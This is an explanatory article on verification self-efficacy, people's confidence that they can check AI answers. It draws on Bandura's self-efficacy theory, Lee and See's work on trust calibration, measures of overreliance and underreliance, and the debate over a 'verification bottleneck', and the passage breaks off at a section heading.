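# Confidence in one's own ability to check AI answers, and how it shapes reliance on them

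## What it means to be confident that you can check an AI answer

Verification self-efficacy is a person's belief that, for a given kind of task, they can tell whether an AI answer is right. In psychology, self-efficacy means belief in one's own capability. The term applies that idea to the use of AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants. These systems produce right and wrong answers in the same fluent style, and the user has to decide which to accept, check or reject.

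Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can also take a common painkiller for a sore back. The chatbot replies that a few days of it will do no harm. She has read medicine leaflets before and thinks she could use one to check whether the reply is correct. This belief is her verification self-efficacy. Her verification ability is how well she actually tells right replies from wrong ones when she checks. She relies on the reply if she takes the painkiller because of it. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

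*Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) follows earlier research in distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, in this case a person's willingness to depend on a chatbot, while reliance is an act that an observer could record. The two don't always match. A person may distrust chatbots in general and still follow a chatbot's reply because the pharmacy is closed.

### Bandura's theory of self-efficacy

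In *Self-efficacy*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1977) tried to explain why very different therapies for phobias worked. He proposed that they all worked by changing what he called an efficacy expectation, "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required to produce the outcomes". He distinguished this from an outcome expectancy, a person's estimate that a given behaviour will lead to a given result. The woman with the painkiller may be quite sure that comparing the reply with the leaflet would expose an error (an outcome expectancy) but doubt that she could understand the leaflet. On Bandura's account, her belief that the comparison would work then has no influence on what she does.

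He argued that efficacy expectations affect whether people attempt something, how much effort they put in and how long they persist when it gets difficult. But people also need the underlying skill and an incentive to use it, since without an incentive they leave undone many things they are certain they could do. Both conditions apply to checking AI answers. Many users know how to look something up but don't bother.

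Bandura named four sources of such beliefs. The most influential is mastery experience, which he called performance accomplishments. Successes raise the belief and repeated failures lower it, especially when the failures come early. A programmer, for example, might come to trust her ability to check AI answers after running an assistant's code and catching bugs several times. Seeing others succeed, such as watching a colleague expose an invented citation, also helps, but less, because the observer has to infer her own ability from someone else's performance. Persuasion is also weak. A trainer can tell people that they are able to spot errors, but a few bad experiences will undo the effect. Bandura warned that encouraging people without giving them the means to perform well tends to lead to failures that discredit the persuader. The fourth source is bodily and emotional state. People who feel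 tense expect to do worse, so a page of dense pharmacology may lower a reader's confidence by making her anxious. But when experimenters gave phobic people false feedback that their bodies were calm, their behaviour changed little or not at all.

Bandura expected a success to raise a person's self-efficacy more when she credits her own skill than when she credits luck or outside help. He also thought that success at an easy task gives her no new information about herself.

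Bandura's theory is harder to apply to AI answers because people often can't tell whether their check succeeded. A person with a fear of heights knows whether she has climbed the tower, but a person who misses a mistake in an answer often never learns of it and will count the check as a success. Mastery experience, the most dependable source of confidence in the treatment of phobias, could therefore be a rather poor one here. Bandura did not test this inference from his theory.

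Bandura also insisted on measuring the belief as precisely as behaviour, and at several points in the process of change. Efficacy expectations differ in magnitude (whether they cover only easy tasks or hard ones too), generality (whether they extend beyond the situation that produced them) and strength (whether they survive a bad experience). Earlier studies had mostly asked patients once, in general terms, how much they expected to benefit from a treatment. Bandura thought their answers mixed hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist, so he was not surprised that the answers had little relation to how much behaviour changed.

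Surveys about AI often ask people how confident they are in general that they can check its answers. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025 who used AI systems at least monthly, and asked how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of chatbot responses. About 79 percent chose "moderately", "quite" or "extremely" confident, and under 5 percent chose "not at all". A respondent who can judge a recipe but not a tax rule has to combine the two into one rating, so we can't tell much from the figure about which answers people feel able to check. Spitzer and Holstein similarly distinguish general efficacy beliefs, which are fairly stable and exist before a task begins, from people's judgments about a particular case.

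### Three beliefs that are easy to merge

"I'm confident using AI for this" can mean several things. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, separated them in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 real uses of generative AI in their jobs. For each use the respondents answered three questions on a five-point scale:

- "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?" The answer measures task self-confidence.
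- "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" The answer measures confidence in the AI.
- How confident are you, in your normal work, "in evaluating the output that AI produces for this task?" The answer measures verification self-efficacy, though Lee and colleagues call it confidence in evaluation.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. The woman with the painkiller could not work out a drug interaction herself, and she may have no view on how good chatbots are at pharmacology, but she can be confident of checking the reply because she can phone a pharmacist. A manager, by contrast, might be able to summarise a 200-page report himself in a week and think that the AI summarises well, but have no idea how to judge its summary in the ten minutes before a meeting.

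Much earlier research considered only two of the beliefs, confidence in the system and confidence in oneself. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) sums up that research by describing reliance as weighing one against the other. This account works reasonably well when the only choice is between one's own answer and the machine's. It leaves out the person who has little confidence in either but can still use the machine's answer safely because she knows how to test it.

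Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, give a further reason to distinguish these beliefs: they may relate to critical thinking in opposite ways, which a single "confidence" score would obscure. They cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's answers reported more.

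People sometimes don't check an AI's answer because they are confident in the AI, whatever they think of their own ability to check. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects, with labels showing how confident the chatbot was. One participant took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already "double-checked", so she would not have to.

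Believing that a particular answer is right also differs from believing that you could prove it. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study with around 22 respondents, measured both beliefs. For one problem, 88.2 percent believed that the solution was correct and 71.4 percent felt able to prove it.

### Why doing and checking come apart

An answer can be easier to check than to find. Checking that 89 times 97 makes 8,633 takes a few seconds with pencil and paper, but finding those two prime numbers from their product takes much longer. Many mathematical proofs that a competent reader can follow in an afternoon may have taken years to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) predicts that, for many tasks, writing a good answer is harder than telling that an answer is wrong. It compares this to the hypothesis in computer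 science that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on the problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Checking someone's hash means calculating it again, which takes as much work as producing it. Recovering the original data from a hash may be extremely hard, but checking a proposed answer takes only one calculation. According to the same paper, people find it easier to criticise a poor story plot than to write a good story, which suggests that checking can also be easier than doing outside mathematics.

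Facts can also be easier to check than to produce, but for a different reason. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which is mainly about language models, draws on cognitive science's old distinction between recall and recognition. Remembering a name, for example, is harder than picking it from a list. A user who once knew the rule on deducting travel costs may recognise it when the chatbot states it. If she never knew the rule, she can't recognise it, and a plausible false version may feel just as familiar as the true one.

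A summary of a long report can take longer to check than to write. An AI can write a fluent one in seconds, but someone has to read the report to find out whether the summary left out an important qualification, because nothing in the summary points to what is missing. Faster ways of checking can miss errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged data that an AI tool had extracted from documents, using the full source text, retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations allowed fast judgments but made participants less likely to detect errors.

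It is less clear whether people feel this difference. In the pilot study, every respondent claimed to be able to solve a simple problem, and 86.4 percent felt able to verify the solution. For complex problems, the shares were 63.6 and 59.1 percent. Respondents therefore felt slightly less able to verify than to solve, contrary to what the proof example would suggest, but the gaps amount to only about three respondents for simple problems and one for complex problems, so I would put no weight on them. Both kinds of confidence fell by more than this between simple and complex problems, which fits Bandura's point about magnitude.

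### How people check an answer

Lee and colleagues' respondents described in their own words how they checked AI output. Of the 319, 125 tested the output against some objective criterion, such as whether it met the client's requirements or whether code ran, and 114 compared it with something outside the answer, including their own knowledge, official documents, web searches and human experts. Only 23 mentioned examining the sources that the AI cited. Warren and colleagues found that reviewing the AI's sources was one of the three most common methods, along with looking up more information online and seeing what other internet users had written. The studies covered different populations, but the form of the question probably explains some of the gap too. Warren and colleagues presented a list of methods, and people more readily report a habit when they see it listed.

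| Way of checking | Example | How an error can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | A concert director in the survey by Lee and colleagues saw that the suggested repertoire was too American for his setting | The reader knows too little about the subject |
| Opening the cited source | A job seeker looked for a post on the listed companies' websites and found none | The page exists but does not support the claim |
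| Searching elsewhere | A nurse compared a pamphlet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines | Other websites repeat the same mistake |
| Recalculating | A user adds up a household budget again | The sum is right and the formula is wrong |
| Running the code | A respondent ran the code for a web application and watched how it behaved | The code runs and computes the wrong thing |
| Asking an expert | A patient telephones the pharmacist | The question leaves out a detail that matters |

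Tools extend what a person can check, but *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that the user must operate the tool correctly, interpret its output and trust that its makers built it properly. Even then, the tool may have tested the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) divides any such check into a claim (what the author states), an artefact (what the computer runs) and a verdict (what the tool reports). Suppose an assistant claims that rents in a city rose by 8 percent and supplies a script to prove it. The user runs the script and it prints 8 percent. If the script silently dropped half the districts, the verdict correctly reports the script's result but does not support the claim about the whole city.

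This happens to specialists as well. The same paper cites a 2026 project by Rammal and colleagues that translated 26 textbooks into the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations kept the meaning, and the result contained many incorrectly formalised statements. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a reader who understands both the formal statement and the textbook's has to judge whether they match.

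### Feeling able and being able

A person who feels able to check an answer may not be able to do it. Spitzer and Holstein note that efficacy beliefs in general need not match real ability, and checking offers many chances for a mismatch. The woman with the painkiller may open one of the links, find an official-looking page about a different drug with a similar name, and come away reassured but wrong. She might have been safer with less confidence, because then she would have rung the pharmacist.

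People can also underestimate their ability to check an answer. A retired nurse might have noticed the problem straight away, but she assumes her knowledge is out of date and never looks. She therefore gets none of the mastery experience that might correct her opinion of herself. Bandura described the same pattern in people who give up too early on what they fear.

Some people judge their limits accurately. Fifty-eight of Lee and colleagues' respondents described obstacles to inspecting AI output, such as knowing too little about the field. One mentioned translation and mathematics as subjects where someone who doesn't know the topic can hardly tell whether an answer is correct. A low score for verification self-efficacy would describe that person fairly, and training aimed only at raising the score would do harm. A researcher can't distinguish this respondent from the retired nurse with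 a questionnaire alone, and has to give both of them answers already known to be correct or incorrect and see which ones they accept.

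## Why the amount of trust and its accuracy are different things

Two people can accept the same number of AI answers and make very different numbers of mistakes. Trust level is how much a person trusts an AI system overall, while trust calibration is how closely that trust matches the system's actual reliability, across tasks and from answer to answer.

### Lee and See's account of appropriate trust

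The distinction between the amount of trust and its accuracy predates chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They opened with pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320, and with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers, losing much of the benefit. Following earlier researchers, Lee and See called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

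Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. In the model they borrowed from social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

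Trust in automation is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call this correspondence calibration. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time on arithmetic and 50 percent of the time on local tax rules, and a user rates her trust at seven out of ten for both. Her resolution is poor because she trusts the chatbot equally on two tasks where its accuracy differs greatly.

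Specificity describes what a person's trust attaches to. When functional specificity is high, the person trusts or doubts particular functions, such as a chatbot's translations or citations, and not just the whole system. When temporal specificity is high, their trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. Lee and See were thinking of machines that perform worse when conditions change. A chatbot can be right in one answer and wrong in the next, so for its users high temporal specificity is close to judging each answer separately.

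People who trust automation readily are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See described a 1993 study in which Singh and colleagues measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a "complacency" scale. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggested, as a question for further research, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

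### Two users who trust the AI equally

To measure accuracy separately from amount, researchers can count a person's errors separately for wrong and right AI answers:

- Overreliance = (wrong AI answers after which the person's final answer is wrong) ÷ (all wrong AI answers)
- Underreliance = (right AI answers after which the person's final answer is wrong) ÷ (all right AI answers)

On yes/no questions, a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer ends up with the right one. With more options, they can reject it and pick another wrong answer, which the formula still counts as overreliance even though they did not follow the AI.

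In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Two users trust it equally, and each accepts 80 of its answers.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 5% |
| Final errors | 32 | 8 |

User A makes 32 errors because she accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. She accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, as she would if she chose at random, while User B accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Both users' trust still looks perfectly calibrated on average, because each accepts 80 percent of all the answers, which equals the AI's accuracy.

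The difference between those two rates is a simple measure of discrimination:

- Discrimination = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

User A scores zero and User B scores 75 percentage points. On yes/no questions, the measure equals 100 percent minus overreliance minus underreliance.

User A would make 20 errors instead of 32 if she accepted every answer, because each answer she rejects has an 80 percent chance of being right. Matching the acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy is therefore a poor rule for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

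### Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each answer and compare this with how often the answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, apply it to people's confidence in their own answers, but the same calculation works for confidence in an AI's answers. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

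ECE = Σ (n_m ÷ N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose User B is 90 percent confident in each of the 80 answers she accepts and gives each of the 20 she rejects a 50 percent chance of being right. If 95 percent of the accepted answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones are right, the gaps are 5 and 30 points, so her expected calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. This figure doesn't show that she was underconfident in the answers she accepted and overconfident in those she rejected.

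Confidence ratings can have an expected calibration error of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. If 80 percent of an AI's answers are right, User A has zero error when she rates every answer "80 percent." User B rates the answers she accepts "95 percent" and the others "20 percent," and she also has zero error if those shares of each group are right. A colleague could use User B's ratings, but not User A's, to find most of the mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, User A is well calibrated on average but has no resolution.

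### Why changing trust across the board trades one error for the other

If someone persuades User A to trust the AI more and she accepts every answer, her overreliance rises to 100 percent and her underreliance falls to zero. If a warning makes her accept only half the answers, still at random, both rates are 50 percent. As long as she can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, the two rates add up to 100 percent no matter how many answers she accepts.

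User B faces a trade-off too, from a better starting point. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes it with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from her response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. One can picture each AI answer leaving the user with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to leave better impressions, but the two groups overlap, and she accepts every answer above some threshold. In the standard version of the theory, the ability to discriminate is

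d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For User A, d′ is zero. For User B it is about 2.5.

If User B becomes more trusting while her ability stays the same, she lowers her threshold for accepting an answer. She might then accept 98 percent of the right answers, but also about 33 percent of the wrong ones. On average she would reject 1.6 right answers and accept 6.6 wrong ones, compared with four of each before. If she becomes stricter and accepts only 11 percent of the wrong answers, she also rejects about 11 percent of the right ones. She would then reject 8.5 right answers and accept 2.1 wrong ones on average. To reduce both kinds of error, she has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, if she accepted 97 percent of the right answers and 8 percent of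 the wrong ones, she would make about four errors in all.

A general change in trust can still reduce the total number of errors. According to *Beyond AI advice*, leaning towards neither acceptance nor rejection works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate, but can hurt when the person is. Someone who rejects most answers from a very accurate system should probably trust it more, even though they will then accept some more wrong answers.

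In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They report that showing explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable improvement overall.

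### When trust ratings and reliance diverge

People's reliance can change while their trust ratings stay about the same. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simple text classifier, and could then change the answer. One group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. When their first answer was wrong and the classifier was right, this group switched to the right answer 38.87 percent of the time, compared with 29.59 percent in the other group. The groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in switching. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the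 size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to report relying on the AI less. A plausible reason is that a reader who has seen good evidence for an answer can accept it without trusting the system that produced it.

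*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, a person may report great trust in a system simply because it agrees with her. Researchers can't resolve this by asking people whether their trust is well calibrated, because people's assessment of their calibration may differ from their actual calibration. Rehman (2026) acknowledges this limitation of his own survey in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*.

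### The dispute over how to define appropriate reliance

Researchers broadly agree that the goal is appropriate reliance, but they disagree about how to score people who had to decide whether to rely on AI answers without knowing which were right.

One approach counts reliance as appropriate if people follow the AI more when it reports high confidence and less when it reports low confidence. Users can act on this standard because they can see the confidence score when they decide. But as Ma and colleagues point out, the score may not reflect whether the answer is correct. Many studies using this measure found that people's trust became better calibrated but their results did not improve. Even if exactly 80 percent of the answers marked "80 percent" are right, users can't tell from the score which ones are wrong. The standard also leaves out what the user knows. A tenant with her lease in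 front of her should reject a wrong figure for her rent, however confident the AI is.

Many researchers instead compare decisions with outcomes, using the formulas for overreliance and underreliance above. Schemmer and colleagues object that these formulas can't distinguish a person who judged the AI's answer correctly from one who would have given the same answer anyway. User B would get the same excellent reliance scores if she had never looked at the AI's answers but already knew 92 of the 100 answers herself, 76 that the AI also got right and 16 that it got wrong.

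Outcome matching also relies on hindsight. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time and a person working alone is right half the time, it makes sense for her to always follow the AI, yet every wrong answer she accepts counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues describe a related contradiction. People assisted by an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, but most of their errors are wrong AI answers they accepted, which suggests they rely on it too much. Suppose a user in the earlier illustration accepts 90 of the 100 answers at random. On average, she accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. Most of her 26 errors count as overreliance, but she would make only 20 if she accepted everything.

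Schemmer and colleagues' solution was to record a first answer and count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) ÷ (cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI answer)
- Relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against a wrong AI answer) ÷ (cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI answer)

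The table, based on one by Raees and Papangelis, compares how the two approaches classify every possible case.

| First answer | AI answer | Final answer | Outcome matching | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
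| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Ten used outcome matching, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two assessed whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this last approach uses odds ratios instead of proportions.

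In the hotel-review experiment, the group that saw the highlighted words had higher relative AI reliance but about the same relative self-reliance (69.45 percent, against 71.87 percent in the other group). This suggests that the participants had not simply become more willing to accept advice. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together outperform either alone, so they did not apply it to this result. The group's final accuracy was 56.30 percent, not significantly better than its 53.85 percent before seeing the advice.

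These measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agree. If both are wrong in the same way, the user could discover the error by checking an outside source, but the measures don't count her success if she does or her failure if she doesn't. They also need a first answer from the user, and someone who asks a chatbot because she has no idea can't give one. Asking for a first answer may also change how people rely on AI. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Guo and colleagues found that participants' reliance was closer to the ideal when they had made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first decision, so their participants may have relied on AI more sensibly than people do in everyday use.

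### Separating poor reliance from poor discrimination

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. Someone who follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker overrelies, and someone who follows it less often underrelies. Following the AI on a single question when its answer was more likely to be right does not count as overreliance, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

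They then divide the person's lost score into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (R − R_m) ÷ (R − R_0)
- Discrimination loss = (R_m − B) ÷ (R − R_0)

B is the person's actual score, and R is the ideal decision-maker's. R_m is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but chooses the best cases for it. R_0 is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher. The denominator is therefore the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

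In another invented example, a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions, 60 about national law and 40 about the user's home town. The AI is right on 54 of the legal questions and 16 of the local ones, so a user who always follows it gets 70 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on law and the user on local matters, and gets 54 + 24 = 78, a gain of eight. The user who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and a discrimination loss of zero, because she made no choices between cases. A second user follows the AI 60 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but chooses the cases at random, so she can expect 54 right answers. Her reliance loss is zero, so telling her to trust the AI less would not address her problem, which is a discrimination loss of 24 ÷ 8 = 3, or three times the available gain.

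Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the law-school questions. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker did, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this hurt their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their results far more. Guo and colleagues concluded that explanations might do more good if they helped people recognise where the AI was likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust. In a 2019 hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from considering their answers.

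The method has limits. When every case is a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases, so they must estimate the ideal score. Guo and colleagues' main estimate effectively gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight, which makes the benchmark too high, although their conclusions held up under a more cautious estimate. Researchers also can't tell from discrimination loss whether a person misjudged the AI or herself. Finally, the ideal decision-maker only chooses between two existing answers, so the framework doesn't account for a real user opening the cited source and learning something that neither answer contained.

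### Answers that are partly right

All these definitions are harder to apply to long chatbot answers. Suppose a reply about a painkiller makes ten claims, and only the one about people with high blood pressure is wrong. If a researcher marks the whole reply as wrong, a reader who rejects it counts as having relied appropriately, even though she has lost nine correct claims. If the researcher marks it as mostly right, a reader who accepts all of it also counts as having relied appropriately, even though the wrong claim could harm her. A reader who accepts the nine correct claims and rejects the wrong one has done better than both, but a researcher can't record that with a single mark for the whole reply.

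Wei and Shang (2026), in *Beyond checking*, recommend judging AI answers claim by claim or on a graded scale. This requires someone to establish independently which claims are right. They cite a study that recorded which of ChatGPT's suggestions 78 translation students accepted or rejected. No independent expert had evaluated each suggestion, so nobody could tell which of the students' decisions were appropriate.

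Some definitions still don't work when claims are counted one by one. A chatbot that states one level of confidence for the whole reply gives the reader no way to match her reliance to each claim. Schemmer and colleagues' measures would need her initial opinion on all ten claims. Guo and colleagues' framework assumes that she adopts either her own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a reader who edits the reply. But because it scores decisions by their payoff, it could give the claim about blood pressure more weight than a harmless error about when the drug came onto the market.

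A person can follow correct AI advice and still get the wrong result. Wei and Shang describe a field study of 315 quiz conversations between students and ChatGPT, in which some students followed correct guidance and still got the question wrong. The formula for underreliance would count those cases as rejected advice.

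## Theories of why confidence in checking might limit good use of AI

A person who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may have checked it badly or not at all, and the reliance measures can't distinguish between the two. Many writers on AI now attribute such failures to a "verification bottleneck", which *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defines as the point at which the time and mental capacity needed to check AI output limit what an organisation can produce.

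### The bottleneck claim

The theory makes two claims. The first is that when AI makes answers easy to produce, the limit on good results shifts from producing answers to checking them. The second is that people who doubt their ability to check don't try, so wrong answers get through. The two claims need separate evidence, because checking could be the limit even if self-doubt played no part.

Some evidence suggests that checking slows work down. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) examines GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to the paper behind the announcement, GPT-5 (a 2025 model) speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.12 to 1.39 once an expert reviews the output and redoes whatever fails. Lijo calculates that review time alone caps the speedup at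 a factor of 3.6. A more accurate model would not raise that cap if experts still spent the same time reviewing every answer.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the claim to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but the cost of verifying it does not fall as fast because verification depends on human time and experience. They say people can verify the output of the first popular AI products, which were for chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. That seems true of an image but not of the chatbot's reply about the painkiller. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how much checking people can do.

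In scientific publishing, if researchers write k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking time per manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). If submissions tripled, a reviewer who used to spend six hours on each paper would have two. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better AI alone probably wouldn't help much, because people could still submit work from less reliable systems and someone would have to check each paper separately.

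*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that checking is not the only limit, because people doing new work would still have to specify what they want even if a machine could check every result perfectly. For example, a test can show a programmer that her algorithm is wrong without showing her the right one.

### Whether the limit is belief or ability

In one version of the claim, people could catch errors but don't look for them because they think they would fail, like the retired nurse who assumes her knowledge is out of date. This follows from Bandura's theory that people avoid what they doubt they can do. In the other version, people can't catch the errors, whatever they believe. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, proposing that accuracy and confidence in verifying both fall as problems become more complex.

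Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) modeled the ability version mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. In their example, the AI succeeds at 65 percent of tasks and the worker at 75 percent. If she caught every AI error, the success rate would rise to about 91 percent, because she would fix three quarters of the AI's failures. Their formula implies that delegating with checking produces more successes than working alone only if she catches more than about 38 percent of the AI's errors.

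Workers in this model also care about how much effort they spend, so some delegate tasks to AI without checking the results, even though more results will be wrong. A tiny difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker does all the work herself or delegates all of it. Workers in the main model have no mistaken beliefs. A weak checker who doesn't check is therefore making the best choice for herself, and encouraging her to be more confident in her checking would only waste her time. Her employer may still be worse off because of her choice.

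### Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence

Decades earlier, Lee and Moray (1992) suggested in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* that industrial operators use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in running the system by hand. For example, an operator who rates her trust at seven and her self-confidence at five would leave the automation on, but she would take over if a run of faults reduced her trust to four.

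Lee tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone probably explain less, since those leanings contributed to the figures.

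Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also found that among about 150 students dispatching trucks in a simulated warehouse, those whose trust in an aid was high relative to their self-confidence more often turned it on. The aid told them when a truck was full. Patton also describes earlier studies in which self-confidence did not match skill. In one from 2003, participants who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use a route-planning aid than those who planned them well. In these studies, the decision to use a machine seems to have depended more on people's beliefs than on their ability.

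The rule has exceptions. In another paper on the pasteurisation plant, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), Lee and Moray report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when staying in manual led to catastrophic failure. Patton cites a 2019 study in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still used it some of the time. There is also reason for caution about plant simulations from that period, because a 2021 attempt to replicate a related experiment by Muir and Moray failed, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

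The comparison between people's confidence in themselves and their confidence in AI can still describe who asks a chatbot for help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people planning events were more likely to request GPT-4's advice if they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves.

The rule is less useful when people have no answer of their own. The woman with the painkiller has almost no confidence that she could work out a drug interaction, so even slight trust in the chatbot would exceed it, and the rule predicts that she will use the reply. It makes the same prediction for a neighbour who knows equally little but has no leaflet to read or pharmacist to phone, because it doesn't account for checking. People without their own answer also have to decide to check without the warning that others get when the chatbot's answer differs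 from theirs.

### A simple model of the decision to check

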